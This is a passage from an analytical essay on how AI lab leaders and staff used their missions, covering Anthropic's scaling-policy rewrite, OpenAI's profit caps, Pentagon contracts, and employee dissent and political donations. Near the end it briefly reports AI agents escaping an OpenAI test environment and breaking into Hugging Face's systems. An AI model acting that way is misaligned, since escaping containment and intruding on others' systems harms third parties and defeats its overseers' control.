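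According to WIRED's *Leaked Memo Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments*, Amodei estimated that the Middle East had at least $100 billion to invest. He wrote that without this money it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier". He proposed to accept only a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", to avoid giving the investors leverage over the company, and he defended the company's opposition to large AI training centers in the region.

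Amodei was unusually candid for a leader presenting a commercial decision as service to the mission. He acknowledged the conflict and argued that staying at the frontier mattered more. But investors can have influence without formal rights, since a company that expects to need more money next year has a reason to keep them happy. The argument also supports taking money from whoever has the most to invest, because staying at the frontier is always harder without it. An employee who disagreed would have had to argue that Anthropic didn't need to be at the frontier, which contradicted its main reason for existing, or that it could find the money elsewhere, which few people outside the executive team could judge.

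### A weaker commitment serves the purpose better

In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, making the promise it had planned in "Core Views". The policy defined capability thresholds, such as a model being able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. If a model reached a threshold, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place, grouped into sets called AI Safety Levels (ASLs).

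The table compares the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the last before a complete rewrite, with the version that took effect on February 24, 2026.

| Subject | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic promise | "Not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophe without safeguards that keep risks acceptable | Anthropic separates its own plans from its advice for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone |
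| If safeguards aren't ready | Use equivalent temporary measures or withdraw the model, and pause training of models at least as capable | Delay if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close competitors have strong safeguards that it hasn't matched |
| Protection against theft by states | Required once models could dramatically accelerate AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
| What most staff can read | Summaries of safety reports | Complete risk reports |

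When Anthropic changed its safety pledge, it kept its existing safeguards but weakened its promises about more capable models. It justified this mainly as a collective action problem, arguing that if careful developers paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

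Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argued that the old promise had begun to harm safety. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he explained that announcing that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to slow down or pause, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments.

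Karnofsky also thought that impossible targets motivate people less than difficult ones, much as a runner does better chasing a personal record than a world record. The old policy had worked well when the target was within reach. To meet the ASL-3 standard, for example, teams across the company had worked together to make it much harder to trick its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons.

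His point about pressure is plausible, because people assess risks less honestly when bad news has serious consequences. But the pressure came from the company's wish to keep going. The new policy makes it easier to report a serious danger partly because no one has to stop in response anymore.

The revision was awkward for employees who had vouched for the old policy. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another commenter said people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky guessed there was some truth in such claims but had seen few specifics about who had promised what. He accepted, though, that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic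 Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that Karnofsky had not been at Anthropic when it made the commitments, though Karnofsky had helped the nonprofit METR develop the idea behind them.

Employees who joined because of the pause promise have a strong moral claim to an explanation, and Anthropic gave a long one. But these employees have little legal recourse. Anthropic uses separate documents to comply with California's SB 53, so breaking the scaling policy would not by itself break that law.

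### Missionaries and Meta's offers

Leaders also used the mission to keep staff from leaving for more money. In the summer of 2025, Meta offered researchers at the leading labs very high pay to join it. Altman told OpenAI's staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries", but he evidently did not expect the mission to be enough for everyone, because he also told them that OpenAI's stock had more room to rise than Meta's and that the company was reviewing researchers' pay.

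Amodei told the *Big Technology* podcast that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers. He thought it unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Meta had picked that person. He also said Meta was trying to buy alignment with the mission, which money couldn't buy. By refusing, Anthropic risked losing good people but avoided a very large pay bill.

Some people left anyway. Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, became chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence lab, and Hyung Won Chung also moved there from OpenAI. Joel Pobar, an engineer who had previously spent about a decade at Meta, returned from Anthropic. Meta was also offering computing power and a chance to build a new lab, so it would be unfair to conclude that they cared only about money.

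Calling people who leave "mercenaries" makes staying look like proof of conviction, whether or not the lab is keeping its promises. It can also strengthen the position of those who stay, since they have now given up money for the lab's promise. Anthropic refused to match Meta's offers in the same month as the Gulf memo. Amodei was praising staff for turning down money for the sake of the mission while telling them that the mission required the company to accept money it would rather not take. The two positions are compatible, since a researcher's raise doesn't buy computing power, but the company's leaders decided whose need for money served the mission.

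### Rationalization and how to test for it

Ashforth and Anand (2003), in *The Normalization of Corruption in Organizations*, examined how wrongdoing becomes routine. Participants seldom think of themselves as corrupt, because they share justifications for what they do. They may appeal to a higher loyalty, compare themselves with others who behave worse, or say that circumstances left them no choice. Newcomers learn these justifications from colleagues along with the rest of the job.

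Leaders at different labs make similar arguments. When they raise capital, they appeal to humanity's interests. They also compare themselves with less careful rivals and say that competition leaves them no choice. But accepting an investment or rewriting a voluntary policy isn't corruption, and an argument that sounds like a rationalization can still be correct, as when a doctor who speeds to reach a dying patient appeals to a higher loyalty.

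A useful test of a leader's appeal to the mission is whether the leader would follow the same argument when it became inconvenient. Suppose a chief executive says that the lab must release a model early because a reckless rival is about to release one. The argument is more credible if the lab said beforehand that it would speed up only in that situation, and if it would hold the model back on learning that the rival was far behind. It is also more credible if someone who doesn't profit from the release decides whether the rival really is close, and if the lab has previously lost money by applying the same reasoning. These checks can't reveal what a leader privately believes, and an honest leader may fail them through poor planning, but they show whether staff could ever use the argument against the person making it.

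### OpenAI's profit caps

OpenAI's case for abolishing the limits on investors' profits fails most of these tests. Altman wrote in his 2025 letter that the capped structure had made sense when a single AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. OpenAI gave a different reason for the caps in 2019, when it said they would make sure that most of the value it created benefited everyone. It warned then that it might change the details "as the world changes", but did not say that the caps depended on having few competitors.

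Competition is also a weak reason for removing a cap on investors' returns. If rivals keep OpenAI's profits modest, investors never reach the cap and lose little if it stays. The cap matters most if OpenAI becomes extremely profitable, which is the outcome it was meant for.

OpenAI also used its need for capital to justify conflicting plans. In December 2024 it argued that the mission would be better served if the for-profit company ran the business and the nonprofit focused on charitable work in fields such as health care and education. Five months later it cited the same mission and the same need for capital to support a plan that left the nonprofit in control. Since the argument supported both plans, something else must have decided between them, most likely the attorneys general, who had legal authority to oversee OpenAI from outside. OpenAI gave up nothing by removing the caps on investors'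 returns, and their removal made it easier to raise money.

OpenAI's leaders could reply that the change may leave the nonprofit better off. If investors and employees had been entitled to the first $1 trillion of profit under the caps, the nonprofit would have received only the profit above that amount. With 26 percent of the shares, it benefits from the first dollar and does better than under the caps unless total profits exceed about $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, it would receive $1.3 trillion through its shares, compared with $4 trillion under the caps. These figures ignore later share sales and the timing of payments. The leaders could add that 26 percent of a company that can raise money is worth more than all the profits above the caps at one that can't. This is a serious argument for the change, and a better one than the number of competitors.

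### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic does better at stating the condition beforehand, since it had always said that it might loosen the policy because of what others did. According to Williams and Freund, the original escape clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor recklessly heading toward imminent catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed loosening if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. It then required Anthropic to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

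In 2026 it rewrote the policy without invoking the clause. It said that the situation it feared, in which careful developers paused while others rushed ahead, "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. Karnofsky argued that waiting until the last moment would have sent a worse signal and left staff working to two incompatible plans. Those are sensible reasons for the change, but they differ from the condition staff could read beforehand.

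The new policy does require Anthropic to keep its protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they are now, and to delay highly capable models in the two situations shown in the table. But neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the most likely reason for wanting to relax safeguards. OpenAI's Charter had a similar gap in its promise to stop competing.

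Anthropic's leaders remain the main judges of the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Amodei and the board approved this revision unanimously. Staff can report violations anonymously, but only of the current policy, and Anthropic had revised it four more times by July 8, 2026. The policy requires outside review of the risk reports only in certain circumstances, so Williams and Freund conclude that for now the company is largely "grading its own homework". Karnofsky also has a personal stake in the company. Before he joined Anthropic, he disclosed in *We’re Not Ready* that he was married to its president and had a financial interest in it through her.

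The revision relieved Anthropic of a burden, but other limits have hurt its business. Its protections against weapons misuse sometimes block legitimate customers, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk in a dispute over two restrictions on military use, as Fortune (2026) reported. Accepting these consequences makes its leaders more believable in general, but it doesn't show that they would have paused a frontier model.

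Their best defense is that the old promise was never going to produce a pause, so admitting this was more honest than waiting to break it. Williams and Freund came to roughly this view after first reacting negatively, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would stop. They also argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for laws that bind everyone. By June 2026 Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was calling for laws that would require outside testing of the most powerful models and let the government block their release. Such a law would put Anthropic at less of a disadvantage than pausing alone, because its rivals would have to obey it too. But it could also stop Anthropic's own models, so asking for it is what one would expect from leaders who meant what they said about collective action.

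## Military contracts at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, 2024–2026

Between 2024 and 2026, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all had to decide how armed forces could use their AI models. Anthropic's leaders refused terms that OpenAI's leaders accepted, and at DeepMind the decision was largely Google's. In 2026 the US Defense Department wanted much the same wording in its contracts with all three, which makes it easier to see how far staff influence depended on who ran the lab.

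### The letter at DeepMind

Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5 percent of its staff, signed a letter dated May 16, 2024, asking the company to drop its contracts with military organizations. The letter, which TIME reviewed, linked to reports on Project Nimbus, under which Google sells cloud computing and AI to Israel's government, including its military. It also linked to allegations that Israel was using AI for mass surveillance and to select bombing targets in Gaza. But the signers named no country and wrote that the letter was "not about the geopolitics of any particular conflict".

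DeepMind staff argued that military work "goes against our mission statement and stated AI Principles". The principles, which Google wrote in response to the Project Maven protest, were a weak basis for the demand because their weapons ban covered only technology meant mainly to injure people. A general-purpose model has no single main purpose, and Google had never promised to turn away military customers. DeepMind's founders had obtained a much broader ban when they sold the lab in 2014, but staff had never seen its text.

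The signers wanted DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google Cloud, to cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and to set up a body to keep those users out. Cutting off Israel's military might have put Google in breach of contract. The $1.2 billion Nimbus deal bars Google and Amazon, the other supplier, from denying their services to particular Israeli government bodies (Breese, 2026, *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*).

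The letter's signers wrote, "We believe [DeepMind's] leadership shares our concerns." At a staff meeting in June, Lila Ibrahim, the lab's chief operating officer, replied that DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of service. She did not address what Google itself might sell to a military. Google workers had told TIME that the company would struggle to enforce those terms because it could see little of what government customers did. One DeepMind employee had told the magazine that military work "isn't really our decision any more". Three months after the letter, Google had done none of the things the signers asked for.

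A similar share of Google's workforce had signed the more successful Maven petition, but that petition was mainly about one small contract. The DeepMind signers wanted their lab to stop a much larger business, in a different part of the company, from selling to a whole class of customers.

### Google removes its pledge

On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the section of its AI Principles titled "AI applications we will not pursue", including its promises on weapons and surveillance. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reports that Google responded to a request for comment with a blog post arguing that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by values such as freedom and equality.

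This is a reason to work with democratic governments, which Google was already doing under the pledge. It doesn't explain why Google needed to be free to build weapons. It is an even worse reason to drop a promise not to build surveillance tools that violate internationally accepted norms, since a company guided by freedom and equality should find that promise easy to keep. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing suggests but does not prove a political motive.

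The change removed the text that DeepMind's staff had quoted nine months earlier. Hassabis, who had negotiated the 2014 ban, publicly explained the change, so staff could no longer assume that the lab's leaders privately agreed with them.

### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic was willing to do military work, with two exceptions. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, where officials used them for tasks such as intelligence analysis and simulation. But it would not let the government use its AI, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose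 and attack targets without human oversight.

Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that in February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing four leading labs to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development and battlefield operations. Amodei said the Pentagon had threatened three actions if Anthropic kept its limits: removing Claude from its systems, labeling the company a "supply chain risk", and forcing the limits' removal under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense. He pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

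Amodei refused on February 26, and on March 4 Anthropic received a letter confirming its designation as a supply chain risk. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei said the designation affected only customers who used Claude directly in work for the department. Anthropic sued on March 9, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a lasting blacklisting would cost the company tens of billions of dollars in contracts over the coming years.

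Support for Amodei inside Anthropic was less visible than the protests at Google, because employees who agree with a refusal have nothing to petition for. The simplest way to back him was to keep working, which still carried some risk because staff owned a large part of a company that could lose a great deal of business. Anyone loyal mainly because of their equity would have had a reason to press Amodei to compromise, but could also have supported him, since a principled refusal might have attracted customers and recruits.

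Curi reported that researchers complicated Anthropic's later efforts to strike a deal with the Pentagon, but did not describe how. They may have criticized possible terms in public, or executives may have expected resignations. Either way, the report suggests that some researchers had been supporting the limits rather than Amodei, and would object if he conceded too much. Their opposition may also have suited him, because a chief executive has a good reason to refuse a concession if he can truthfully say that the best scientists would leave over it.

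The government also had reasons to settle that were unrelated to Anthropic's staff. By May the White House was moving toward working with the company again because its best models were too powerful to ignore, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). A separate 20-day clash then took Anthropic's newest models offline. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that the clash began when Amazon, an Anthropic investor, warned of a way around the models' safeguards, and that security experts later disputed the warning.

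### OpenAI signs, then apologizes

OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's limits, but after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI signed its own agreement allowing "all lawful use". *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman then apologized publicly for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

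OpenAI's objectors had an advantage over DeepMind's signers because they could quote a position their leaders had just taken. Altman could hardly tell them that the limits were naive or bad for the country. But the boycott probably mattered at least as much. It threatened OpenAI's revenue, and a company facing both angry customers and angry staff would want to repair the deal quickly even if it thought the staff were wrong.

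It is hard to judge how much protection they won. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the government would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. But OpenAI had published only a small part of the contract, and he warned that other clauses might undermine the guarantee. An employee who stayed because of the renegotiation was relying on Altman's description of a contract that most staff couldn't read in full.

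### Google signs a looser agreement

In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Breese reported that this covered mission planning and weapons targeting. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

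Google and the Pentagon agreed that Gemini "is not intended for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Bullock reads the deal as also requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses. He did not find that requirement in the published part of OpenAI's contract. One DeepMind researcher said that today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone. The researcher was more worried that the deal would set the terms for later models that can.

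Around 600 employees signed a letter to Pichai opposing the deal, and the number later reached about 1,000. That is roughly a quarter as many as signed the letter against Project Maven, and the company has grown a great deal since then. Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. Kanchwala's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* reports that he resigned because it lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance.

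Employees gave Nolan several reasons why Google no longer gives in to staff pressure as it did in 2018. Layoffs have made people more cautious. After Maven, the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organize. Many staff did not know about the Pentagon agreement because Google never clearly announced it internally. Google could also point out that its competitors had accepted similar terms, and that the one company to refuse was fighting the government in court.

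Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had considered DeepMind her "dream company", struggled even to raise the subject. Her team looked for socially beneficial uses of AI, and in August 2025 she asked colleagues how they could do that without discussing Project Nimbus. A senior manager turned down her request to talk about it at a team meeting. She told Breese that the company also deleted her links to news articles containing the word "genocide", citing a rule against aggressive language.

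Liguori stopped working the day after Google announced the Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and vacation time, and formally resigned in October. She had once wanted DeepMind to succeed, but came to think its success would do harm. In her farewell letter, she wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in today's society would "definitely be a net evil" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

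Liguori's contract barred her for life from disparaging DeepMind. She published it and criticized the company anyway, at the risk of a lawsuit. In early November a Google executive told staff in Britain that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. OpenAI had similarly backed down over its exit agreements in 2024. In both cases, one or two people took a serious personal risk and won everyone more freedom to speak, but the business decisions they criticized did not change.

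### A union at DeepMind

Some of DeepMind's British staff have tried to replace petitions with a right to negotiate. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at the lab voted 98 percent in favor of seeking recognition, which would let their union and another, Unite, bargain for about 1,000 people in London. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports Google's reply that there had been no vote among staff in general. The organizers wanted Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

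CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) traces the union campaign to Google's decision to abandon its pledge in 2025. Although the pledge had given staff little practical help, losing it therefore gave them a reason to seek something they could enforce.

Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. If those talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent body that can force an employer to recognize them (Reuters, 2026). By December 1, a vote among the London office's 1,200 employees was approaching, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), which describes the campaign with the help of two anonymous supporters. A simple majority of those voting would decide the outcome. Meanwhile, Google had opened its British offices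 to recruiters from a third union, Prospect, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

Even if the organizers win, they may not get to negotiate over military contracts. DeepMind argues that bargaining would cover matters such as hours and holidays, not which technologies people work on. In May its spokesperson had already described the unions' request as one to bargain on "pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). Compulsory recognition in Britain usually covers only those subjects, though an employer can agree to discuss more. Of the union's demands, the right to refuse certain work has the best chance, because it is the easiest to present as a condition of employment.

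### The three labs compared

The table applies the five questions to each lab.

| Question | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did staff say the mission required? | No military customers in 2024; a ban on AI for weapons and abusive surveillance in 2026 | Apparently the same as their leaders: defense work within two limits | Apparently that OpenAI respect the limits it had endorsed |
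| With or against leaders? | Against Google, with little visible help from DeepMind's leaders | With them during the refusal, less so during settlement efforts | Against them |
| What did it cost? | Little for most signers; Turner and Liguori gave up their jobs | A risk to the value of their shares | At least one senior employee's job |
| What changed? | More freedom for former staff to criticize, but the contracts stayed | Anthropic kept its limits and became a "supply chain risk" | An apology and a promise to renegotiate |
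| What else could explain it? | Politics, competition and fear of Anthropic's fate | Amodei's own convictions and the company's reputation | The customer boycott |

Staff at Anthropic got more than staff at the other two labs and had to ask for less. Amodei might have refused the Pentagon's terms even without employees' support, so his refusal is weak evidence of their power. A DeepMind union supporter told Steinhorn that Anthropic's people are "Dario-pilled", meaning blindly devoted to their founder and mission. But the supporter works for a competitor, and outsiders can't tell devotion from agreement until the leader changes course. The reported trouble over a settlement is evidence against blind devotion, at least among the researchers involved.

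Anthropic's leaders and staff also agreed on a position that DeepMind's 2024 signers would have rejected. Amodei was proud of Claude's role in military intelligence, while the signers wanted to cut off every military user. The two groups of employees had joined labs with similar missions, but they disagreed about whether benefiting humanity includes using AI to defend a democracy.

DeepMind's staff have leverage over the lab's managers, but Google signs the contracts. Steinhorn's sources said that the lab worries a great deal about losing researchers and has had no layoffs in years, which gives its managers a strong reason to listen. Google, however, has been cutting jobs elsewhere. Even if Hassabis took his researchers' side, he could lose, as he did when he sought independence for the lab. As with Maven, equity explains little here.

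Staff have signed letters across companies to counter the argument that a rival will do the work anyway. That argument would have failed if staff at every lab had refused to work on unrestricted military AI. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that while Anthropic was resisting the Pentagon, the other three labs were negotiating with it and debating internally what to accept. Curi reported that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed high-profile letters at pivotal moments in the companies' dealings with the government. But signing a letter doesn't commit anyone to refuse work, and by May Anthropic was the only leading lab still resisting.

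### Should staff decide military use at all?

Many people think that elected governments, not companies or their employees, should decide how a country's armed forces use AI. The Blaze's *Why Big Tech's biggest just signed on* (2026), for example, criticized Anthropic for having "tried to dictate how the government used its platform". Voters can remove a president, but not Amodei or a research engineer. Many of DeepMind's staff live in London and have no vote in the United States, and only one in twenty DeepMind employees signed the 2024 letter. An army also needs to know that a tool will work in an emergency, whatever its maker thinks of the war. Researchers know a lot about how a model might fail, but usually much less about what an enemy is doing.

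However, "any lawful purpose" leaves many decisions to unelected officials. Legal experts told Nolan that US authorities can already buy personal data from brokers and have AI combine it, which would amount to mass surveillance of Americans. This is lawful mainly because Congress has not forbidden it. When a company refuses to help, the public at least learns that the question is unsettled, and the government can still buy from another company, as it did when Anthropic refused.

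The democratic objection is convincing against a company that wants to approve individual operations after selling its model to an army. It is much weaker against a company that states its limits before signing, because a government that dislikes them can decline the contract, and weaker still against an engineer who asks to work on something else. The moral right of refusal that DeepMind's organizers want would leave Google free to serve the Pentagon with willing staff. Nothing would change for the military if only a few researchers used that right, but if most did, they would have something close to the veto that critics object to.

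## Dissent and dismissals at OpenAI in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI's staff argued with their leaders about more than the Pentagon. They objected to the political spending of the company's president, and hundreds of them asked the US government to help prepare ways of slowing AI development. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, who responded by urging their former colleagues to hold the company to its mission.

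### The end of the mission alignment team

In 2024 OpenAI set up a team to promote its mission. By February 2026 it had broken the team up and moved its seven members to other work, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist". It was the third such team OpenAI had dissolved in less than two years, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

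It is unclear how much staff lost. A team that promotes a mission might take up colleagues' objections, or it might teach them that whatever the company does is what the mission requires. Altman had named Achiam the team's leader the day Mira Murati and two senior researchers announced they were leaving, so part of the purpose may have been to reassure the remaining staff. But the team's members could at least raise the mission as part of their job, whereas an engineer on a product team who asks whether the product benefits humanity is taking time away from building it.

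Soon afterwards, at least one senior employee resigned over the Pentagon agreement. Most employees who disagreed with OpenAI's leaders stayed and relied on internal messages, their own money and a petition.

### Brockman and Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates it supports. Investors and executives in the AI industry set it up in 2025, and it campaigns against candidates who want stricter regulation of AI or limits on new data centers (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). The group says it supports federal rules and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation.

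Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, promised it $50 million and paid half in 2025. Brockman said the money was personal. Some employees still saw the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Less than three years earlier, nearly all of OpenAI's staff had demanded Brockman's return.

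In May 2026 employees raised the matter with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, at a meeting that one of them called tense. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that they wanted the company to clarify its relationship with the super PAC, Leading the Future. On June 1 the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed a public statement for staff, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). In it, OpenAI said that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that it did not direct Leading the Future or have any view of its operations.

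Some critics were pleased. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement, and his colleague Shantanu Jain pointed out that staff could now show it to people working in Congress. But OpenAI had left out of the statement that Lehane advised on setting up the super PAC. Transformer also reported that Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated group, wrote in a May text message that OpenAI was one of four organizations funding his project. OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that the company had given any money.

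Leamer may have been treating Brockman's money as OpenAI's. That would make the denials true, but it would also support the employees' complaint, because if people inside the network thought of OpenAI as a funder, a congressional aide could reasonably think so too.

### Staff donations to the other side

By mid-July seven current employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded partly to counter Leading the Future. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that $200,000 of it came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who works on AI's harms to society, and a little over $15,000 from the other six combined. The revolt was therefore narrower than the total suggests. Wolfe, who had praised the June statement, gave $5,000.

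Cerón Uribe said that four years of safety research might be wasted unless it led to rules that held private companies accountable. He also gave $200,000 to a group backing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and was running for Congress. Including smaller gifts to candidates, he donated at least $428,000. His donations supported efforts to pass laws that could slow down his own employer, which is much stronger evidence of conviction than signing a letter.

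More employees gave directly to candidates. People who listed OpenAI as their employer contributed about $220,000 to Bores and two other candidates. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, describe this as a split within OpenAI that put its workers on the same side as Anthropic, a direct competitor. In the experiments with Israeli political camps, people who identified strongly with their own side punished moves toward the other. OpenAI donors who accepted siding with Anthropic presumably cared more about regulation than about the rivalry.

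None of this came close to matching the industry's money. Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, roughly a hundredth of what Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised. In the main contest, however, Bores narrowly lost even though groups that favored AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him, compared with the roughly $8.2 million Leading the Future spent opposing him.

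### Why Brockman stopped giving

Ten days after the June 1 statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". He wrote that he felt terrible that the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He made no public announcement, and *The New York Times* first reported the news on September 30.

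The message is good evidence that staff influenced Brockman, because he mentioned their discontent alongside the decision. He also told only the people he worked with about the decision, whereas someone giving in to public criticism would normally want the public to know. He may have had other reasons for discretion, such as not wanting to embarrass the group's other donors.

Leading the Future had said in February that Brockman's second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, so he was already late when employees confronted Lehane in May. Earlier complaints may have made him hesitate, or he may have had doubts of his own, since he said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. The publicity about employees' gifts to Guardrails Alliance can't explain his decision, because it came a month after his Slack message.

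Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. That is probably right, although the group had an obvious interest in claiming a victory. The word "forced" in Lovely's headline is stronger than anything Brockman wrote. He did not rule out giving again, and Leading the Future kept his first $25 million and $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### Changes in OpenAI's lobbying

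OpenAI's positions on legislation also moved toward those of critics on its staff. Earlier in the year it supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Employees expressed disappointment, and within weeks OpenAI withdrew its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315. It later backed a California bill on independent audits, though only at the last minute. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped bring about the change.

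An OpenAI spokesperson agreed that there was a lot of internal debate but said the speed of the company's technological progress ultimately drove its policy. The policy also has a commercial explanation, since a company that expects national rules has good reason to help write the state laws that Congress might copy. People close to the AI companies told Curi that executives now regarded some regulation as inevitable and were trying to shape it. OpenAI suggested that SB 315, the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 could set the standard for federal law.

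After OpenAI endorsed SB 315, an affiliate of the super PAC Leading the Future endorsed it too. Leading the Future itself endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions of dollars against its co-author. If the group was following OpenAI, a few dissatisfied employees had indirectly influenced an organization they were trying to defeat. But it kept funding opponents of strict regulation, so its endorsements may have been mostly tactical.

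### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

In July OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from one of its test environments and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The following week, employees of several labs warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems.

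The petition had 1,171 signers on July 29, and the software developer Simon Willison reported 1,324 a few days later. OpenAI employees accounted for 394, according to a letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni published in October. The letter also credits Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, with coining the term "pacing".

AI company employees signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this is a request to prepare for coordination, and nobody would have to slow down yet. ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) made the request sound more drastic than it was.

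Senior executives could therefore sign it too. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, did, as did Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI said it agreed, and Altman said on a podcast that week that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. In 2024 only four current OpenAI employees had signed the "Right to Warn" letter, all anonymously. About a hundred times as many signed the new petition, but it made no demands of their employer and their bosses had signed it too.

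The petition may still help people who want to hold a lab to its word. Executives had often argued that competition made it pointless for one company to stop alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, accepted this in a comment published with the petition, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The signers' request would weaken that argument, because if governments could verify that every leading lab had slowed down, an executive who wanted to carry on would need a different justification.

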